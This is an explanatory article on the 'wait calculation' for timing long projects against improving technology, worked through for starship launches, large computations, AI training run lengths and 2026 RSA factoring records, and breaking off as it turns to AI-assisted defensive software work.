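# The Wait Calculation: Whether to Delay a Project While Technology Improves, and How Far It Applies to Defenses Built with AI

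## Being overtaken by later technology: the problem and its terms

The wait calculation, which some writers call the wait equation, is a way of choosing when to start a long project when the tools for it keep getting faster. Someone who waits five years to start loses that time but works with a better tool than someone who starts today, and on a long enough job can finish first. Writers on spaceflight worked out the calculation for starships, and a group of astronomers did so for large computer runs. More recently, people have applied it to artificial intelligence, where the tools improve within months and some of the jobs are urgent.

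Science fiction writers described the problem before anyone did the mathematics. In A. E. van Vogt's short story "Far Centaurus", published in the magazine *Astounding* in January 1944, four friends set out on a 500-year voyage to the star system Alpha Centauri, using a drug to sleep for decades at a time. Near the end of the trip, the survivors wake and hear human voices on the radio. While they slept, people on Earth had learned to make the crossing in three hours and had settled the planets. John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor, had described the idea in a letter to van Vogt, but a similar story had already appeared in 1940. In Don Wilcox's "The Voyage That Lasted 600 Years", the travellers arrive to find a colony that newer ships can reach in six years. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017), a post on a website about interstellar flight, gives Robert Heinlein's novel *Time for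 the Stars* as another example.

An older example is Bernhard Kellermann's German novel *Der Tunnel* (1913), in which an engineer, Mac Allan, spends 26 years building a railway tunnel under the Atlantic. In the usual retelling, aircraft cross the ocean so quickly by the time the tunnel opens that nobody wants to take the train. Centauri Dreams' *A Radium Age Take on the 'Wait Equation'* (2022) gives this version, with a quotation from the German writer Florian Illies. Kellermann's last chapter is different and closer to the wait calculation. Allan's first train reaches Europe in about 24 hours, while the big German airships need 36, and he counts on low fares to keep the tunnel busy. But he admits in a newspaper article that all his machines are out of date, and that other people have since bored through the Rocky Mountains in less time than his drills would have needed. A crew that started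 ten years after Allan with the newer drills would have dug the tunnel in less time, but Kellermann doesn't give the numbers needed to tell whether it would have finished before him.

According to his colleague Gregory Matloff, the physicist Robert Forward liked to show a plot of human speed against time and point out that if someone launched a ship on a thousand-year voyage today, somebody else could fly the same mission a century later in a hundred years. The second crew would arrive 800 years before the first.

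The formal treatments began half as a joke, with computers. In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* whether an astronomer with a fixed budget and a very large calculation should buy a computer now or wait and buy a faster one. At about the same time, M. G. Millis, who works on spaceflight, coined the phrase "incessant obsolescence" for the same problem with starships. In *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, Millis (2011) postulates that whenever a probe leaves, a later probe will reach the destination sooner and with more modern equipment. He also records a rival name from the novelist David Brin, "Zeno's paradox in reverse".

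Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, showed that if growth is steady, one departure date is better than all the others, so the postulate is wrong if taken literally to mean that no date is ever good enough. The name "wait calculation" comes from his paper, as does "incentive trap", his term for the situation in which nobody sets out because each expects someone who leaves later to overtake them. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, extended the calculation to speeds near that of light, where speed can no longer double. In later writing on AI, the slow ship stands for a person's years of professional or academic work, and the fast ship for an AI system that appears a little later and does the same work in a fraction of the time.

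### Doubling time, growth rate and job length

All of these treatments assume exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. If a tool's speed doubles every two years, the tool will be four times as fast as today's after four years and 32 times as fast after ten. If its speed instead rose every two years by a fixed amount equal to today's speed, it would be only six times as fast after ten years.

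The *doubling time*, h, is the time it takes for the speed of the best available tool to double. After t years, the best tool available is 2^(t/h) times as fast as today's. Two measurements are enough to estimate h. Heller used a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one metre per second, and the Voyager 1 spacecraft, which was leaving the solar system in 2015 at about 17,000 metres per second. That increase is a little over 14 doublings in 211 years, or about one every 15 years. Two measurements can't show how evenly speed grew between them. Heller notes that speed records jumped whenever a new technology arrived, and he does not claim that the trend will continue.

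A doubling every 15 years is the same as a rise of 4.72 percent a year. The later formulas are simpler with the *growth rate*, g, which is the continuous rate at which the tool's speed grows. It equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the doubling time. For Heller's vehicles, g is 0.046 per year, almost the same as the yearly percentage. For a tool that doubles in speed every two years, g is 0.35 per year, but the speed rises by 41 percent over a year. The percentage is higher because each month's gain builds on the gains of the months before it.

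The *job length*, N, is how long the whole job would take at the speed of today's tool. It measures an amount of work, as "a three-day walk" measures a distance, so the job may not actually take that long. With a tool four times as fast, a job with a length of ten years takes two and a half years.

If someone waits s years, then buys the best tool on sale and works with it to the end, the job is done after

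finish = s + N ÷ 2^(s/h)

years from today. The first term is the wait and the second is the work. Here is the result for a job of ten years and a tool that doubles in speed every two years:

| Wait before starting (years) | Speed of the tool (today = 1) | Time at work (years) | Finish (years from today) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 1.25 | 7.25 |
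| 8 | 16 | 0.625 | 8.6 |

The team that starts at once finishes last. The team that waits four years finishes three and a half years before it. The late team catches up sixteen months after starting, when the first team has been working for more than five years.

Waiting longer eventually delays the finish, because each further two years of waiting halves the time the work takes and so saves less than the two years before. The first two-year wait shortens the work by five years, the second by two and a half, and the third by only one and a quarter, which is less than the two years spent waiting. The best time to start this job is after about 3.6 years, but anyone who starts between year three and year four finishes within a month of the earliest possible date.

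Job length matters as much as the pace of progress. With the same two-year doubling, one month of waiting makes the tool about 3 percent faster. On a ten-year job, that saves more than three months of work, so the team finishes sooner by waiting. A two-year job is shortened by only about three weeks, which is less than the month spent waiting, so the team would finish sooner by starting immediately.

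These figures depend on assumptions that a starship meets better than most projects do. One is that the team that starts at once keeps its original tool for all ten years, as a ship in flight keeps its engine. A tool that nobody can replace during the job is a *locked-in tool*. The figures also assume that the faster tool speeds up the whole job, including any testing or paperwork, that the job stays the same size during the wait, and that the doublings keep arriving on schedule.

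The formula also assumes that everyone wants to finish early. Millis lists conditions under which the worry about obsolescence no longer applies, and several of them change N or h. A nearer destination or a breakthrough in propulsion shortens the job, and a slowdown in technology lengthens the doubling time. The other conditions concern the mission's purpose. If a colony ship has no particular destination, no later ship can get there first. A space agency that mainly wants to stimulate new technology should, in Millis's view, launch soon and often. Centauri Dreams makes a similar exception for missions meant to spread life over very long ages, because a delay of a few centuries hardly matters to them.

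### Defensive projects built with AI

A *defensive project* is work meant to reduce the harm that attackers, accidents or dangerous AI capabilities could do. Such a project is built with AI when AI systems do a large share of the labour. Three examples from software:

- rewriting old programs from C, a language in which a small slip can let an attacker tamper with the computer's memory, into a "memory-safe" language that rules out most such slips;
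- writing mathematical proofs, which a computer then checks step by step, that a program cannot misbehave in some specified way;
- searching widely used software for security flaws and patching them before attackers find them.

Each of these can take skilled people years by hand, but AI tools have been getting faster at this sort of work, which gives a reason to delay. Suppose a company owns a large body of C code. Its engineers estimate that rewriting it would take ten years with present tools, and they expect the tools to double in speed every two years. Based on the figures in the table, the company should wait three or four years before starting. It would then finish the safe version well before a team that began this week.

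Waiting also saves money. If a year of work costs the same whenever it happens, a rewrite that starts in year four costs a quarter as much as one that starts today, and a rewrite that starts in year eight costs a sixteenth as much. Starting after year four means finishing later, but the cost keeps falling, so a manager concerned about the budget has a reason to wait even longer than the wait calculation recommends. The engineers may also prefer to wait, since few people want to spend most of a decade on something that a newcomer with a better tool will finish first, and there is always other work to do in the meantime.

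However, the company differs from the starship in two ways that affect the answer. Its programmers can switch to a newer AI model in the middle of the job, while a crew between the stars cannot change its engine. Also, delaying the voyage does not harm the destination, but each year the company delays the rewrite, the old C code stays in use with its flaws.

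## When to launch a starship

For a starship, the job length N is the time the trip would take with today's fastest ship. The engine is a locked-in tool, so the formula for the finish date applies without adjustment. Trying a few values gives a rough estimate of the best wait, while calculus gives the exact wait and how long the trip should last.

### The best departure date

The formula, s + N·2^(−s/h), is easier to work with when the growth rate g replaces the doubling time. A ship that leaves after s years arrives

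arrival = s + N·e^(−gs)

years from today, where e is about 2.718. The earliest arrival lies where the travel time falls exactly as fast as the wait grows, which means that the derivative with respect to s is zero:

1 − gN·e^(−gs) = 0

This gives e^(gs) = gN. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

best wait = (1/g)·ln(gN)

The second derivative, g²N·e^(−gs), is always positive, so the curve has one lowest point and no others.

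A crew that leaves on the best date travels for 1/g years, however far away the star is. Substituting e^(gs) = gN into the travel time gives N ÷ (gN), and the job length, N, cancels.

If the trip would take R years with the current ship, one more day of waiting shortens it by gR days. The crew should wait as long as this saves more than a day of travel, which is true when R is longer than 1/g. Once R is shorter than 1/g, waiting another day would make them arrive later, so they should go.

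The *critical duration* is 1/g, or about 1.44 doubling times. If the trip would take less time than that, gN is less than 1 and its logarithm is negative. The calculated best wait is then also negative, so the crew should leave now.

The ten-year software rewrite, with tools that double in speed every two years, provides a check on the formula. In that example, g is 0.35 per year and the critical duration is 2.9 years. The natural logarithm of 10 ÷ 2.9 is about 1.24, and multiplying it by 2.9 years gives 3.6 years, the same wait given earlier.

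### Kennedy's trip to Barnard's Star

Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light-years away. He started from a ship that flies at 150 kilometres per second, which would take 12,000 years to get there. That is roughly ten times the speed at which the New Horizons probe would cross Pluto's orbit, according to Centauri Dreams.

He then assumed that the power available to a civilisation grows by 1.4 percent a year. A ship's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so quadrupling the power only doubles the speed. Speed therefore grows at half the rate of power, about 0.7 percent a year, and doubles about once a century. At that rate, the critical duration is about 144 years.

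The trip is 83 times as long as that. The logarithm of 83 is 4.42, and 4.42 times 144 is about 636 years. Kennedy gives the wait as "about 635 years" and the journey as 145 years, for an arrival about 780 years from now. The same assumptions give these arrivals for other departure dates:

| Departure (years from now) | Travel time (years) | Arrival (years from now) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
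| 200 | 2,990 | 3,190 |
| 400 | 744 | 1,144 |
| 500 | 371 | 871 |
| 600 | 185 | 785 |
| 635 | 145 | 780 |
| 690 | 99 | 789 |
| 800 | 46 | 846 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1,011 |

A ship that left today would have covered only about a twentieth of the distance when the ship of year 635 set out, and the later ship would pass it within eight years. The choice matters much less around the best date, since anyone who leaves between year 600 and year 690 arrives within ten years of the earliest possible date. Kennedy's paper also mentions leaving in year 690, which a crew might well prefer because they would spend about 45 fewer years on board and arrive only about nine years later.

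A much slower starting speed lengthens the best wait by relatively little. At one twenty-thousandth of the speed of light, the trip to Barnard's Star takes 120,000 years, ten times as long as before, but with the same growth rate the best wait rises by only about 331 years, to about 967. The wait depends on the logarithm of the job's length, so each tenfold increase in length adds the same number of years to the wait and none to the journey that follows it. A planner who misjudges the length of a very long job by a factor of two gets the departure date wrong by only one doubling time.

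Heller reports a different total for Kennedy's trip, 712 years from 2006, and Centauri Dreams repeated that figure in 2017. Kennedy's assumptions give 780 years, the sum of his 635 and 145. Heller also describes the 1.4 percent as growth in speed. If speed grew that fast, it would double every 50 years and the 12,000-year trip would end after about 440 years, which matches neither total.

### A faster trend, and the speed of light

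Kennedy based his growth rate on the economy's use of power, while Heller used the speeds of vehicles from the locomotive of 1804 to Voyager 1. Heller found a doubling time of 15 years, less than a sixth of Kennedy's. This shortens the critical duration, which Heller calls the "incentive travel time", to 21.6 years. If today's ships can reach a target in less time than that, waiting for better ones never brings an earlier arrival.

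His worked example is a trip that would take 100 years with the ship at hand. The best plan is to wait 33 years and then travel for a little under 22, arriving in year 55. At Kennedy's growth rate, the same crew should leave immediately, because waiting only helps on trips longer than 144 years. With a 15-year doubling time, the crew on Kennedy's own 12,000-year trip should leave in about year 137 and would arrive in about year 158, more than six centuries before Kennedy's date.

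However, speed can't keep doubling, because no ship can travel faster than light. Heller therefore also considered a version in which the probe's kinetic energy grows fourfold every 15 years. At low speeds, this doubles the speed. Near the speed of light, each increase in energy adds less speed than the one before, and no amount of energy can bring the trip to Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, below 4.3 years. Since later ships gain less than the simple formula predicts, the best departure comes earlier. For the 100-year trip, the best wait falls only slightly, from 33.1 years to 32.8.

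The same calculation gives a threshold speed for launching. A ship must fly at 19.9 percent of the speed of light to cover the 4.3 light-years to Alpha Centauri in 21.6 years, and Heller's relativistic version lowers this to 19.6 percent. Once a probe that fast can be built, there is no reason to delay launching it to Alpha Centauri. More distant stars have higher thresholds, such as 36 percent for Sirius and 57 percent for 70 Ophiuchi, which is 16.6 light-years away.

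Heller points out that the threshold of 19.6 percent of the speed of light is close to the 20 percent planned for Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push tiny probes to the stars with lasers. That match depends on the 15-year doubling. With Kennedy's growth rate, the threshold for Alpha Centauri is about 3 percent.

Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate have "dramatic effects" on the predictions and that readers should accept his numbers with reservation. He estimates that changing either of his reference speeds by a factor of two would move the doubling time by about a year. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that horses could gallop at 45 miles an hour long before 1804, about twenty times Heller's figure for the locomotive. Starting the trend from the horse's speed lengthens the doubling time to about 22 years.

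Another reader objected to the other end of the line, where Heller plots Voyager 1 in 2015, when it was leaving the solar system. It left Earth in the 1970s, and the reader argued that the speeds of departing spacecraft have hardly risen since the 1960s. A third proposed that the record is a chain of S-shaped curves, one for each kind of vehicle, and that chemical rockets are near the top of theirs. This is the most serious problem for the calculation, because a crew can't use the average over two centuries to predict what will happen while they wait. On the flat part of a curve, g is close to zero, the critical duration is very long, and a crew gains almost nothing by waiting unless a new kind of engine appears.

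A mistake in the growth rate can also go unnoticed, since the rest of the arithmetic still works. In *Q*, on his blog, Appell (2020) independently derived the best wait for a 53,000-year trip to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star. He got a wait of 852 years and a voyage of 144 years, which are correct for his growth rate of 0.0069 per year. But he meant to take that rate from two speeds, 27 metres per second in 1800 and 24,000 metres per second in 2010. Those speeds give a rate nearly five times as high, 0.032 per year, which would make the wait about 230 years and the voyage about 31.

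### The incentive trap

Voyagers who expect a later ship to overtake them have a reason to stay at home this year, and it seems that they will have the same reason every year after that. Because of this incentive trap, a civilisation able to reach the stars might never set out.

Kennedy argues that the reason to wait runs out on a date the voyagers can calculate. In his example, anyone who leaves before about year 635 is right to expect that a later ship will get there first. From then on, a ship that leaves later also arrives later. Kennedy calls it irrational to keep waiting after that for fear of faster ships, since anyone who does so has misunderstood how growth works. He suggests that a civilisation able to launch several ships could spread the launches around the best date, so that each crew knows that others will be there to meet them or will soon follow.

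This removes the endless delay, but a delay of more than six centuries is still rational. One reader of Centauri Dreams argued that choosing to leave after one's own death is the same as choosing to do nothing, because the people alive at the time will make their own decision. Kennedy replied that the calculation would matter to rival groups trying to colonise the same world, since a group that leaves at the wrong time could arrive last. That is a good reason for people alive six centuries from now to do the calculation, but it doesn't answer the reader's point about people today.

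Kennedy's second argument against waiting out of fear is that leaving earlier may turn out to be better if growth rates change. That depends on when the change comes. If growth in his example stops in year 400, the trip takes 744 years whenever the crew leaves after that, and a crew that keeps to the old plan of waiting until year 635 wastes 235 years. If speed instead grows at half the assumed rate from the beginning, the best wait lengthens to about 1,070 years, because the trip is still so long that even slow improvement is worth waiting for. Slower growth favours an early departure only when the trip is already shorter than the new critical duration.

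But faster growth gives a crew that is ready to go a reason to wait. If the doubling time halves just as the best launch date arrives, the critical duration drops from 144 years to 72, and the crew should wait another 50 years. They would then arrive about 22 years sooner than if they had left on schedule. Kennedy (2013), in *The Wait Calculation*, suggested that accelerating growth might strengthen the trap. If growth kept accelerating, the best launch date could keep getting later.

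His confidence in a steady rate comes from history. Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006) summarises the evidence he used. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, and the population did not recover until 1600. But about 150 years after the plague, European ships were reaching the Americas and the Far East, and by 1522 one expedition had sailed around the world. Recessions that used to last eight to ten years now last months. Paul Gilster, who writes the site and trained as a medievalist, found this optimism hard to accept.

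The examples support the view that growth recovers from disasters. They are weaker evidence for a constant rate, because a recovery that takes a century and a half is a long interruption to a wait of 635 years. They also concern trade, population and shipping in general, while the formula uses the growth rate of the fastest ship's speed. The economy can grow steadily for decades without anyone building a faster ship.

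### Holding out for a breakthrough

Kennedy thinks a crew that has reached the best launch date should not wait in the hope that a breakthrough, such as an entirely new kind of engine, will beat steady growth. He argues that overall growth is the sum of many connected sectors, so a discovery in one of them is unlikely to change the overall trend much. In his reply on Centauri Dreams, he added that innovations are a product of the growth rate, not separate from it. The growth rate already includes ordinary inventions, so a crew that expects extra growth from them is counting them twice.

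Kennedy's argument holds if unexpected leaps in ship speed happen about once in a thousand years, but not if they happen once a century. In Kennedy's example, suppose that each year brings a one in a thousand chance of a discovery that makes ships five times as fast, on top of normal growth. The crew should then leave about 16 years later than the original best date, unless the discovery comes first, which is a small change to the plan. If the chance is one in a hundred each year, they should hold out for up to about 110 years.

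Heller's speed records jump with each new technology, which makes leaps look more common than that, and he treats Starshot as the next one. If speed kept doubling every 15 years from Voyager 1's, it would reach 20 percent of the speed of light in 2191. Starshot's planners were aiming for about 2040, so success would come about 150 years ahead of the trend. Leaving for Alpha Centauri on a conventional rocket in the 2020s would then have been a bad mistake, because the journey would take tens of thousands of years.

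The leap has not come yet. The investor Yuri Milner announced Starshot in 2016 and pledged $100 million for a proof of concept. The plan was to aim 100 gigawatts of laser light for ten minutes at a sail attached to a probe about as heavy as a paperclip. According to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, most of the money never appeared, and the project's director, Pete Worden, said his team had put it "on hold". Philip Lubin, the physicist whose work inspired the design, said his group received less than $200,000 over eight years.

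James Benford, who led Starshot's sail team for several years, disputes that account. In *Starshot Is a Success Part I*, Benford (2026) writes that the project paused in 2024 to reorganise and look for wider support, and that nobody has cancelled it. He estimates that the first phase, which looked for problems that would make the idea impossible, cost about $25 million. He says the team found credible solutions to the major problems, but that these are only concepts and experiments must still confirm them. On either account, nobody has built the laser or a full-sized sail.

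Starshot's need for cheaper lasers also gives Kennedy's argument some support. Kelvin Long, an engineer who joined the project early, told Scientific American that the price of laser power has to fall from about $100 per watt to between one and five cents. Mason Peck, an engineering professor at Cornell who also worked on Starshot, expects the price to fall over time, much as computer chips improved. A jump in spacecraft speed would then depend on years of gradual progress in another industry, which is close to Kennedy's picture of connected sectors. But a trend line based only on spacecraft speeds would not have predicted the jump.

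Long now thinks a launch is more likely in 30 or 40 years than in the 20 that Milner hoped for, which would still be well over a century ahead of Heller's trend. The probe would be of little use to Kennedy's colonists, though, because it carries no people and flies past its target without stopping. Benford writes that during the pause the people who did the first phase have moved to other programmes, so whoever starts the second will have to relearn part of what they knew.

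## When to start a long computation

A large computation is like an interstellar voyage if the people running it buy one computer at the start and use it until the end. The computer is the locked-in tool, and the job length is the time the calculation would take on the best machine the budget can buy today. Gottbrath and colleagues worked out this case for astronomers.

The astronomers took their growth rate from Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. In their version, the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, which makes the critical duration about 26 months. They should start a shorter calculation now and put off a longer one until they can afford a machine that does it in 26 months.

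Their example is a calculation that would take 41.2 months on a machine bought today. The best plan is to wait 12 months, when the same money buys a machine 1.6 times as fast. The calculation then takes 26 months, so the astronomers finish in month 38, about three months before a group that started at once.

Delaying a year saves only three months, but waiting saves much more on longer jobs. If the group waits a little over three years before starting a ten-year calculation, it finishes in five and a half years, including the wait.

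The only cost the paper considers is the price of the computer. Adding the electricity bill would usually strengthen the case for waiting, because a group that runs its machine for 26 months pays for less power than one that runs a similar machine for 41 months.

Gottbrath and colleagues also conclude from this result that astronomers should pick calculations that will take 26 months on the machine they are about to buy. New machines get about 2.7 times as fast every 26 months, so a group that follows this advice can take on a problem 2.7 times as large each time it replaces its computer.

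### The longest wait that costs nothing

A group might also ask how long it can wait without finishing any later than if it had started at once. To find out, set the finish date equal to the job length, with all times in months:

s + N ÷ 2^(s/18) = N

This rearranges to

N = s ÷ (1 − 2^(−s/18))

No simple formula gives s from N, but trying a few values will find it. For a 40-month job, s is a little over 24 months, which Gottbrath and colleagues round to 25. The group can wait two years, buy a computer, run the job for about 16 months and still finish in month 40. It would finish earliest, in month 37, by waiting 11 months.

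| Job length (months) | Best wait | Finish after the best wait | Months saved | Longest wait that costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 29.7 | 0.3 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 11.2 | 37.2 | 2.8 | 24.3 |
| 60 | 21.7 | 47.7 | 12.3 | 51.9 |
| 120 | 39.7 | 65.7 | 54.3 | 118.8 |

Gottbrath and colleagues say that a ten-month wait on the 40-month job saves five months, but their own formula gives 2.8.

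When a job is only slightly longer than the critical duration, the longest wait that doesn't delay the finish is about twice the wait that gives the earliest finish. For very long jobs, it is almost the whole job length. A group with a ten-year calculation could wait nine years and eleven months, compute for a little over five weeks, and finish at about the same time as a group that had worked throughout. A manager who checks only whether a delay would make the project finish later could therefore accept this one, even though the best wait would finish the project more than four years sooner.

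The longest free wait is also riskier than the best wait. Suppose the group with the 40-month job expects speed to double every 18 months, but it doubles every 24. If the group waits the full 24 months, it finishes about four months later than if it had started immediately. If it waits 11 months, it finishes at almost the same time as if it had started immediately, so it only misses out on the time it hoped to save.

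### A fixed deadline

Developers of AI systems face a similar choice, because training a large model means running a learning program on many chips for weeks or months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) reverses the astronomers' question by asking when a developer with a fixed budget should start in order to do the most computation before a fixed deadline. A later start gives the developer better chips but less time to run them.

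Let T be the deadline and S the date on which the developer buys the chips and starts. The amount of computation the budget buys per day grows at the rate g, so on date S it is H₀·e^(gS), where H₀ is today's amount. The run lasts from S to T. The total computation is

total = H₀·e^(gS)·(T − S)

To find the best start date, take the derivative with respect to S:

H₀·e^(gS)·[g(T − S) − 1]

This is zero when the expression in square brackets is zero, which gives

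T − S = 1/g

If more time than 1/g remains before the deadline, the derivative is positive, so waiting increases the total. If less remains, waiting reduces it. The best run therefore lasts 1/g, whether the deadline is in 2030 or 2040.

This is the critical duration again, and the astronomers' problem and the developer's must have the same answer. If another start date allowed more computation by the deadline, starting then would also finish the original amount before the deadline, and the run of length 1/g would not finish that amount soonest.

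Sevilla and colleagues, who wrote the article for the research organisation Epoch AI, first considered only improvements in hardware. Most AI developers train their models on graphics processors, or GPUs, and an earlier Epoch study found that the computation a dollar buys on these chips doubles every 2.46 years. At that growth rate, 0.281 per year, the best length for a training run is about 3.55 years. Gottbrath's astronomers should not wait at all at this slower rate, because their 41.2-month calculation is slightly shorter than the new critical duration of 42.6 months.

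Software also improves, as better algorithms reduce the computation a developer needs to get the same result. Sevilla and colleagues took their figure for this improvement from a study of image-recognition systems, which found a 44-fold improvement in seven years, or a growth rate of 0.541 per year. Better software multiplies the benefit of better chips, so the two growth rates add up to 0.822 per year. The best run then lasts only 1.22 years.

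Training budgets were also growing, by a factor of about 2.8 a year. A developer who expects more money next year has another reason to wait, and accounting for budget growth shortens the best run length to 6.5 months. The article originally gave 2.5 months because it used a mistaken growth rate for budgets, which Epoch corrected in 2023. All of these figures assume that the developer buys the chips and keeps the same set for the whole run.

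In its 2025 update, Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve threefold each year and that the computation a dollar buys grows by 35 percent. The growth rates are the natural logarithms of 3 and 1.35, about 1.10 and 0.30. Dividing 1 by their sum, 1.40 per year, gives 8.6 months. Epoch's range is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because algorithmic progress is hard to measure and could be between twofold and sixfold a year.

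Most training runs are still shorter than this limit, but they are getting longer. In a sample of 38 of the largest language models released since 2020, Epoch found that training time grew by about 40 percent a year. If that continues, the longest runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer training has accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so developers who reach the limit will need to add chips faster to keep computation growing at the same rate.

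### How long developers actually train

In 2023, a student project supervised by Epoch researchers compared the 2022 model with records of real training runs. It began with 746 runs, but most records lacked the run's length, and only 95 had enough information for most of the comparisons.

The longest of the 95 runs took place in 2019 and lasted six months. That is longer than the strictest version of the limit, which newer data had by then lowered to 5.4 months. This version allows for better chips, better software and growing budgets. The other versions were all nine months or more.

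The records did not support the model's account of how developers choose a start date. A developer who delays a run to get better chips would presumably buy the best ones available when the run starts. But the average run used a chip that had come out 2.54 years earlier, and developers got about half as much computation per dollar as the best hardware would have given them. The chips in large runs, those that used more than 10^20 arithmetic operations, were three years old on average.

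The model also predicts that among runs from the same year, longer ones will tend to use worse chips because they started earlier. The project found no sign of this except in 2016, for which it had only four runs.

One likely reason is that new chips come out only every year or two, while most runs last weeks or a few months. A developer who delays a run by a month will usually buy the same chip. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains openly available models, told the project that they do not plan around future hardware and software because the improvements are too hard to predict.

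An upper limit on run length can be correct even if nobody is trying to follow it. Developers in a hurry to release a model will choose a shorter run than the calculation recommends, which is still within the limit. Sevilla and colleagues also argue that, because competing labs start runs at different times, the model trained with the most computation in any given quarter will come from the lab whose run was closest to the best length.

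That argument works best when the labs have similar budgets. The total computation changes slowly around the best run length, so timing matters less than it may seem. By the formula above, a run half as long as the best one achieves 82 percent of the maximum, and one twice as long achieves 74 percent. If the best length is 8.6 months, a developer who trains for three months gets about two thirds of the maximum. A rival who spends twice as much on chips can easily make up for a badly timed start.

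Jaime Sevilla, one of Epoch's founders, wrote in a later comment that large runs often took up to 90 days, and that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expects a limit of roughly a year to hold while chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. The records are consistent with that limit, but they are weak evidence that improving chips and algorithms explain it, because any other reason to avoid very long runs would produce the same pattern.

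### The factoring records of 2026

A series of code-breaking records shows what can happen when a large computation suddenly becomes easier. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on the difficulty of *factoring*, which here means finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number. The company RSA published a list of these products as a challenge, and researchers have been working through it since the 1990s.

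In 2020, a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number. According to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), this took about 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years. The team spread the work over tens of thousands of machines and finished in a few months.

That record stood for six years, until Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, broke Lu's record with RSA-896, which has 270 decimal digits (the 896 is its length in binary digits). Weis (2026) says in *RSA-896* that he factored it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and prints the two primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the work ran on idle GPUs.

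Lu and Weis both used existing mathematical methods. Lu used the number field sieve, the algorithm behind the 2020 record. It first collects billions of numerical relations, a step called sieving, and then combines them by solving a very large system of equations. According to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's Slovak-language summary of Lu's technical report, Lu moved the heavy parts of an existing open-source program to GPUs. Cognition's AI agents helped write and tune the code. The main computation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, and Lu estimates that he made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known approach. Weis also used existing software, which Claude adapted for GPUs, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), and his run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

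Lu finished his run before Weis's ten-day computation began, so nobody overtook him during it, though the sixteen days make his case look like that of van Vogt's travellers meeting the faster ship. There is also little sign that Weis had a faster method. A researcher who helped factor RSA-250 told Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation. If another ten digits triple the work again, Weis had about three times as much to do as Lu, and he used a little more than twice as much GPU time. The comparison is rough because the two may have used different GPUs, but it suggests that Weis won the record mainly by using more chips.

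The change since 2020 is a better example for the wait calculation. At three times the work of RSA-250, RSA-260 would have taken about 8,100 core-years with the 2020 software. A group that started in April 2020 with 1,000 cores and kept the same machines and program would have expected to finish in 2028. Lu would have overtaken it while it still had more than a year and a half of work left. A group with the resources of the RSA-250 team might have needed about a year, finishing long before anyone had Lu's software. Although both groups had the same number to factor and could expect the same improvement, the small group should have waited and the large one should have started.

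Neither group could have known in 2020 when the improvement would come. It came as a jump, as vehicle speed records often do, and a trend in chip prices would not have predicted it. It also came from people who rewrote the software because they wanted to factor a particular number. The wait calculation includes only the options of starting and waiting, and omits the one Lu took, which was to improve the tool himself.

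*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, lists RSA-896 as the largest number factored as of 1 December 2026. RSA-2048, the size in common use, was still unbroken, and the site estimates that it is 35 billion times as hard to factor with the same algorithm. On Weis's GPUs, factoring it would take almost a billion years. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.46 years, someone with the same budget should wait about 69 years and then compute for three and a half. But that answer assumes 28 more doublings, and few people would trust any trend in computing for that long.

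### Six shared premises

The starship crew, the astronomers and the AI developers all arrive at the same critical duration because their calculations rest on the same six premises:

1. Growth is steady and known. The planner must know the growth rate before the wait begins, and it must stay the same until the work starts. Epoch's range of 6.1 to 14.2 months shows how much the answer can move when researchers disagree about the rate.

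2. The tool is locked in. Without this premise, an early starter could take advantage of later improvements as well, and would have much less reason to wait.

3. The whole job speeds up. Real jobs have parts that improve at different rates. Of the 2,700 core-years spent on RSA-250, sieving took 2,450 and the system of equations took 250. If someone made only the sieving ten times as fast, the total would fall to 495 core-years, so the whole job would be about five and a half times as fast.

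4. Only the finish date matters. Half a voyage or half a factorisation is worth nothing by itself, so the group loses nothing by having no partial results during the wait. Epoch's developer has a fixed deadline and cares only about the amount of computation done by then. In either version, the calculation leaves out the cost of the work and any harm that occurs before it is finished.

5. The job stays the same size, and nobody opposes it. Barnard's Star will be about as far away when Kennedy's crew leaves as it is now. RSA-260 has had the same 260 digits since its publication, and nobody could add more to keep Lu from factoring it.

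6. Progress arrives whoever waits. The astronomers can go to the beach because chip makers will keep improving their products without them. This is reasonable for one small group of customers. It is less certain when the people who are waiting are also the ones who would pay for the better tool or build it, as Lu and Weis did with their factoring software.

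## How fast AI improves at defensive work

An astronomer who assumes that chips will keep improving can check decades of prices, but someone planning a defensive project with AI has only a few years of measurements. Those measurements cover three things that people often confuse. *Speed* is how quickly a tool does a task it can already do. *Price* is what a given result costs. *Reach* is how long or difficult a task can be before the tool starts to fail.

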